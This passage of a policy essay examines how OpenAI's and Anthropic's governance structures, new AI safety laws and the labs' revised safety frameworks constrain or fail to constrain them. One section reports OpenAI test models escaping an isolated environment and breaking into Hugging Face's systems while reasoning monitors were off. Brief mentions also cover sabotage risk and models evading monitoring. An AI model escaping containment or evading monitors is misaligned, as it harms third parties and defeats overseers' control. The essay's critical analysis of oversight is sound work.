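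The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, but the 2024 document that sets out its powers is not public. Removing a model's refusals for use on a classified network sounds like a safety issue. Selling to an army at all might count as an ordinary commercial decision, in which case the directors could balance the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain faulted the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where mission and profit conflict, such as lobbying.

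The nonprofit also appoints every director of the commercial company, but this power means less because the two boards have almost the same members. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. This is fairly unlikely while the nonprofit keeps its 26%, because the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes to outvote it.

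In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. The attorneys general made OpenAI keep the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it is therefore not legally binding.

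### Whether OpenAI has kept the agreement

Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each of the 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI had met another eight, for which there is little or no public evidence. It judged three potentially broken, one partly met and one uncertain, and said it was too early to judge the last two. The group is not neutral, since it includes lawyers from organisations that campaigned against the restructuring, but its count fairly reflects how little outsiders can check.

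The five that it rated as met include the committee's power to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models too. This is the best evidence that the structures meant to enforce OpenAI's mission constrain its decisions, since Kolter was under oath and a late release costs money. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether management would have waited anyway. He did say that nobody had pushed back, which could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that would cost the company little.

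The most serious doubt concerns the duty to consider only the mission. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The software that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only about a week later, after Hugging Face had made it public.

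Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and the dates support this, but they do not show that a director put profit ahead of safety. The duty concerns what directors take into account, and staff can make bad safety decisions without any director thinking about money. Establishing a breach would require knowing what the board and the committee had heard before July and how they had responded. The attorneys general can ask, because the agreement gives them regular meetings with the nonprofit's directors and the company's senior managers.

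The group found two other possible breaches, one concerning resources and the other independence. OpenAI must give the nonprofit the staff it reasonably needs, but no public evidence shows that anyone oversees the company full time, and the committee's members are all part-time. The agreement also requires most of the commercial company's directors to be independent. Altman is the only director who works there, so on a narrow reading OpenAI complies easily. But the group found that most of the directors had business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector, and the two who joined in July 2026 both run companies that are significant customers.

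Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general appear to have answered the assessment directly. OpenAI had already said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and in August it promised new safeguards and slower training. In September, before the late October deadline, it dealt with one of the gaps by adding a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The new director, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also joined the safety committee.

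Christiano's appointment looks like more than a formality. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The agreement may come under pressure when OpenAI sells shares to the public. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure held down the company's valuation. They could refuse, but they would be weighing the mission against the interests of a very large employer.

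### What the court decided in Musk v. OpenAI

Kolter testified in a lawsuit that might have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, argued that its leaders had broken a charitable trust, an obligation to use donated money for the purpose the donor intended. He also claimed they had unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit's work into a business.

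Musk lost in May 2026 because he had brought the claims too late. The deadline for suing generally starts to run when the claimant knew or should have known of the harm, and a court that finds it has passed does not need to decide whether the defendant did anything wrong. The outcome therefore does not show whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise years earlier or had never made one.

OpenAI won the case, but no court approved its conduct. Musk's complaint was mainly about the company's move towards profit, so even a full judgment might have barely addressed the safety duties that OpenAI accepted in October 2025, which the attorneys general can still enforce.

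The case also suggests that when officials do not enforce a mission, a wealthy competitor is more likely to do so than an ordinary donor. Musk had the money for a long lawsuit, and a victory could have seriously weakened OpenAI, a competitor of his own company. Donors without such an interest have little reason to spend years in court over a benefit to humanity in general.

### Who controls Anthropic

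Anthropic has no agreement of this kind with an attorney general. It relies on dividing power among its shareholders. Its October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
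| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

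*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders' share works. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to use it, it follows the split among the Class A votes. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The trust's share has no expiry date.

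If outside investors wanted Anthropic to accept a large customer's contract that crossed one of its red lines, the founders could outvote them. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of shareholder votes "regardless of how they vote". This is valuable protection for the mission, but only if the founders choose to use it that way.

If Anthropic's management wanted a contract that the trust opposed, the trustees could not veto it themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but it would presumably have to do so through the board. The trust chooses four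 of the seven directors, and four votes are enough to block a contract or replace the chief executive. If those directors disagreed with the trust, it could replace them.

This makes the trust stronger than management on paper, but using that power is a slow way to stop a single contract, and the trustees would first have to find out about the contract. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the certificate in force before the offering required Anthropic to warn the trust about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A sensitive sale to a customer would not obviously trigger such a warning. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer even the release of a dangerous model to the board.

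An empty seat can also remove the trust's majority. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie. If the board had split along those lines over a contract just before the offering, the shareholders' directors would have won, although the trust was formally in control.

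The founders could not take away the trust's power by an ordinary amendment to the certificate of incorporation, because the trust could block it at either of two stages. The board must first approve an amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. A class of shares also normally gets its own vote on any change that would damage its special rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T.

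From the beginning, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who helped to design the trust called it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) and said that the required majority would grow over time. In the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, loops later reported a voting threshold for such changes, found in documents obtained from the State of Delaware. But the trust agreement itself was still unpublished in October 2026, and loops could only presume that it contained the means of dissolving the trust.

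Since the offering, the employees' Class E shares have carried votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, presumably through these votes. Both groups would use their shares to approve a change that removes some or all of the trust's power over the board. The founders' share could then decide who sits in the seats that the trust had filled.

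If this reading is right, the employees decide whether the founders can overrule the trust. This might help the mission, since many of them joined because of it. But they also own stock, and the founders would probably most want to overrule the trust when refusing a deal would cost stockholders a lot of money.

The trust chooses its own new members, although the founders helped pick the first ones. Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four serving in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That is a reasonable worry in a dispute about whether a model is dangerous, but the trustees' backgrounds seem quite suitable for a dispute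 about surveillance or war.

Once the founders' share lapses, the trust keeps its majority and outside investors gain real influence over the remaining seats. KSL reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so that investors cannot replace them all at once. This arrangement partly addresses the problem of a "type shift", in which different people inherit a promise, because the trust stays in place after the founders leave.

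Anthropic's structure gives power to people who are likely to care about the mission. OpenAI's directors are less independent but have a stricter duty on safety decisions.

### Laws that turn published frameworks into duties

Legislators have started to make the promises in labs' safety frameworks enforceable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about the risks or how well they follow the framework. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

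New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect at the start of 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply, including by writing and following a safety framework. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's requirements still apply to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

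The American penalties are tiny by comparison. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue. SB 53 adds very little to E, the expected legal penalty in the previous section's inequality. It may add more to p, the chance that outsiders notice, because companies must publish their changes and report their accidents.

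OpenAI's response to these laws shows one drawback. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code, alongside its older and more demanding Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework omits the older one's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the new one it only "may" seek their input. The new framework largely applies to models released to customers, not to those used inside the company.

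OpenAI has not withdrawn the older promises, but according to the group, the penalties under SB 53 apply to the new framework. One would expect this from a law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules, since a company takes less legal risk by publishing less demanding ones. California and the EU both limit this tendency by setting a legal minimum for what a framework must contain, though in fairly general terms. Critics have already alleged that OpenAI broke California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

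None of the three laws governs which customers a lab accepts. Sanctions and export controls limit sales, but they apply to every company, whatever its mission. A lab could comply fully with its framework and still sell the model to any police force, bank or army that may lawfully buy it.

These laws cover military work even less. The EU's act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lab's framework can satisfy SB 53 without addressing the Pentagon's lawful uses of a model. The laws can still affect the military indirectly, because armed forces often use a version of a model that a lab has tested for commercial release. But those tests check for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control, and they would not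 reveal an agency's plan to use the model to watch the country's own citizens.

Securities law may give outsiders slightly more recourse. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors can sue if its prospectus contained an important falsehood, which could include a false claim about which uses the company permits. But the law penalizes the falsehood, so Anthropic could still change its rules and announce the change. Anthropic also warned investors that its mission may reduce profits, which makes it harder for them to complain when it turns down a contract.

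The lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, and they don't oblige any supplier to refuse. Anthropic's directors could defend keeping its two exceptions under their duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit, but they could probably have defended giving them up under the same duty.

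## How the labs have rewritten their own commitments

The labs' managers can legally revise most of the labs' promises, and often do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each loosened at least one promise that once looked firm, and have kept or tightened others.

### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, for instance to "develop or use weapons". This made the weapons rule slightly broader by covering use as well as development, but OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare". On a plain reading, an army could use ChatGPT to schedule its supply trucks under the new text but not under the old one.

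OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer document. After the news site The Intercept noticed the deletion, the company added that some national security uses fit its mission, citing its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A few days later Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said the old rule had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it ruled out uses the company wanted to see.

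Makanju's explanation is more informative than the one about clarity. The ban had not kept OpenAI out of all military work, since the company joined a DARPA cybersecurity competition in August 2023, while the ban was still in force. But if the ban was deterring customers OpenAI wanted, it had some effect, and OpenAI responded by removing it. By comparison, dropping "safely" from the mission in its 2024 tax filing did not change what any customer was allowed to do.

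### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The principles listed "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote at the time that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

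On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights, and commits to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

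Before 2025, an employee who objected to a weapons project could point to a line in the lab's policy that forbade it. Since then, the employee has had to persuade a manager that the project's risks outweigh its benefits, which is much harder when a customer is waiting.

Google's old list would still have allowed it to sell a general-purpose model such as Gemini to the Pentagon for most office and intelligence work, because injuring people is not such a model's principal purpose. The list would have made it harder for Google to accept an "any lawful use" term, because armed forces can lawfully use weapons.

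### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic kept its general usage policy and made exceptions to it by contract. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. Its bans on weapons design and use, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. Anthropic reasoned that a rule written for the general public also blocked beneficial work by carefully chosen customers.

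Anthropic's change was narrower than OpenAI's or Google's, and the company outlined it publicly, but the terms for each agency are in unpublished contracts.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers what the company itself may build and release. Anthropic (2026) says it built the original policy around if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

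The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

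Some people believed that Anthropic had promised even more. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical review of that model's release, reports that Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never published such a promise, so it could abandon it without revising any public document.

Anthropic did keep an important part of the written promise. In May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, although it was not sure the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams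 and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The same day, it published version 2.0, which extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the new version dealt only with security, while the old one had aimed for "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's control. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the level below.

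Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excused the company from protecting its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It came out on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that it had met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. This reasoning is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic was not about to be held to the requirement.

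The most important early change was to a footnote about competitors. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that the pledge to pause "has always been conditional". This is too generous to Anthropic about the first year, when the exception would almost never have applied. The later exception could apply to any ordinary rival. Anthropic had therefore allowed itself to match careless competitors 16 months before it dropped the pledge, and many readers evidently missed the change.

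### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At the higher thresholds, developers should be able to make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and should have security good enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model. The company says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

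The company's main reason for giving up the pledge is the collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before keeping it required any great sacrifice.

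Anthropic also gives several practical reasons. It found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build, since the research organisation RAND had described its top standard of security as "currently not possible".

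Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to pass them easily, but it says it chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy created a bad incentive. Anthropic itself decided when a model had crossed a threshold, and crossing one could mean enormous costs or a pause, so the company had a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed one.

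On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. If a model crossed that threshold, the policy then in force required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, but it no longer had to make the detailed case.

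### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accuse Anthropic of making the pledge look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund broadly accept this, writing that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They also identify a practical loss. A company that stops training its best model sends a strong signal that it considers the danger serious, which might push governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and explaining why it is going ahead anyway will not have the same effect. Without the pledge, going ahead would also do less damage to Anthropic's reputation.

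They defend the change by arguing that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the footnote to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge openly, give its reasons and offer something else. They first reacted rather negatively but now prefer the last option, and they stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

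This is a good argument against keeping a promise that the company expected to break. It is a weaker defence of what Anthropic put in its place, because Anthropic could have made other promises and kept them. Williams and Freund themselves suggest some, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have addressed the bad incentives by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold, since its own reluctance to find out would then matter much less. It agrees that third parties should ideally judge such arguments, but it did not let them make the decision.

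Anthropic did take on some new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover its public models and the riskiest models it uses only internally, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". The officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts for consistency with it, but a surveillance contract would probably pass because the policy covers only catastrophic risks.

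One of the new duties gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust something close to a veto. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This check is unusual because people with no financial stake must also accept the argument. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so in principle it could remove the requirement.

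### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in certain circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing. The current wording covers three situations.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
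| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's policy does not require it to delay anything in the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and one of them is careless. The original pledge would have been hardest to keep in that situation. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is a statement of attitude more than a commitment.

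The two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of normal progress into one. For example, if a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, models improve by a factor of 9, and at double the pace they would improve by a factor of 81.

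### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and the changes do not all go in one direction.

Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, clarified that doubling referred to the progress of AI itself, a harder test to meet than doubling how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic said that this did not significantly change the substance, although in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened outside scrutiny. The trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report, approves the reviewers and must receive regular briefings. Version 3.3, of 26 May, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules on reporting individual models' risks between Risk Reports.

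Version 3.4, of 8 July, narrowed the definition of a highly capable model again. AI can double the pace of progress without crossing the threshold if overall progress is no faster than before. This would happen if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI's work, and that work brought it back up to normal. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. But the change postpones the point at which its promises to delay apply, and at which it must arrange an external review if it heavily redacts its report.

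The same version lets Anthropic share the full Risk Report with as few as 200 employees, whereas it used to share the report with all staff who had ordinary clearance. In exchange, Anthropic must tell the public whenever it has redacted something. Its page on the policy, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists 3.4 as the latest version.

Anthropic has also met some of its new commitments. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, with a section on changes to the policy. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one of its harder goals on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. It had promised to develop an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding when it set the goal, so the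 target was a meaningful one, although Anthropic wrote both the goal and the assessment.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Google and OpenAI had made their safety frameworks conditional on competitors' actions a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Google deleted its list of forbidden applications and published a revised Frontier Safety Framework on the same day. There, Google warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

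OpenAI followed on 15 April 2025 with a new version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to adapt to a changing field. One objection, which also applies to the replacement argument, is that almost any lab can point to a less careful one.

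OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's when a lab knows little about its rivals' precautions, which is often the case. OpenAI must keep its full safeguards unless it has a reason to lower them, whereas Anthropic can now proceed with a more modest set unless evidence about its rivals requires it to do more.

A conditional promise can still be worth more than an unconditional one that nobody believes. A lab that promises to stop if its rivals stop loses little ground in the race by keeping its word, so they have less reason to expect it to cheat. But every lab can wait for the others to go first, and none can be sure that the others have really stopped. The labs therefore need a common limit and a way to measure whether each of them has reached it.

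### The proposals of late 2026

The labs began to discuss such limits publicly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A month later, Anthropic promised in its Roadmap a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

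OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed that labs agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A lower figure means a stronger model. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Accepting that slight disadvantage makes OpenAI's proposal somewhat more credible.

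On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into company policy, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved, and wanted labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argued that labs had to share the rules so that cautious ones would not fall behind. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes the text as it stands, though Altman and Brockman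 offered it as a starting point for negotiation.

Amodei published a second essay on the same day, addressing Williams and Freund's complaint in the spring that a company which blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including independent audits, evaluators placed inside the companies and a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI.

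Anthropic also unilaterally promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the restraint to cost the company much.

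In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait. He assumed that once AI began improving itself in earnest, six more generations of Claude would bring it to a critical level of capability. Six such waits total only 12 weeks. Amodei called the measure a "first small step" and an experiment, so the two largely agree that it is small. Still, the promise does not depend on any rival, and the policy had been moving away from promises of that kind since February.

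Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining figures, as Mowshowitz had urged four days earlier, and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he thought pretraining loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks in detail.

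The most serious problem is that the figure misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A lab could also stay within the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training to worsen the figure without weakening the model. Finally, a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

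Kaplan's numbers are strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using it alongside other measurements, so their positions are closer than they look. Each company also has an interest in which measure is chosen, because a limit that restricts one lab early may not restrict another. By early December they agreed that common limits were desirable but had not settled on one.

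### What the dates and the wording can prove

Most of the loosening came close to a deal or a product launch.

| Change | Date | What happened nearby |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops "military and warfare" | 10 January 2024 | It was already working with DARPA; it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril 11 months later |
| Anthropic makes exceptions for governments | June 2024 | It announced its partnership with Palantir in November |
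| Google deletes its list of forbidden applications | 4 February 2025 | It won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July |
| OpenAI adds its clause on competitors | 15 April 2025 | It released o3 the next day |
| Anthropic narrows the ASL-3 security standard | 14 May 2025 | It released Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause | 24 February 2026 | It had raised $30 billion 12 days earlier, and Amodei met the defence secretary the same day |

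The timing of the deals doesn't prove that they caused the changes, because large AI companies announce deals and models so often that almost any revision will fall near one. As governments grew more interested in AI, labs would also have received more offers and might separately have become more willing to do military work, which could explain both the deals and the changes. Even where a lab did change a rule with customers in mind, we can't tell from the date alone whether a particular customer had asked for it. For OpenAI's 2024 change, Makanju's explanation is better evidence of a commercial or military motive than the timing.

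Competition with other labs, the reason Anthropic itself gives, is a much more likely explanation for version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy than the Pentagon's demand, despite the coincidence in timing. The demand concerned Anthropic's two red lines, which do not come from that policy, and Anthropic refused it that same week. Anthropic had also set at least one goal in the accompanying Roadmap by 19 February, five days before the meeting.

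Comparing the texts shows that managers and boards could revise the promises without anyone else's consent, and that Anthropic sometimes changed a requirement shortly before it would have applied. We can't tell from the texts what a company would have done under the old wording. Faced with a dangerous model and a careless rival, Anthropic could have paused as it had pledged, used the pledge's footnote to carry on, or decided that the model had not quite reached the threshold, all of which the 2024 text allowed. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. Yet nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back its next model for at least six weeks, which Amodei lists among the company's voluntary actions.

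## Audits of whether companies keep their voluntary promises

A company can leave a promise on its website for years without keeping it, so comparing old and new policies won't reveal every broken promise. Outside researchers have checked some promises more directly by collecting and grading what companies publish about their own conduct.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on product safety, system security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Breaking a commitment carried no penalty, and the government set up no system for checking compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

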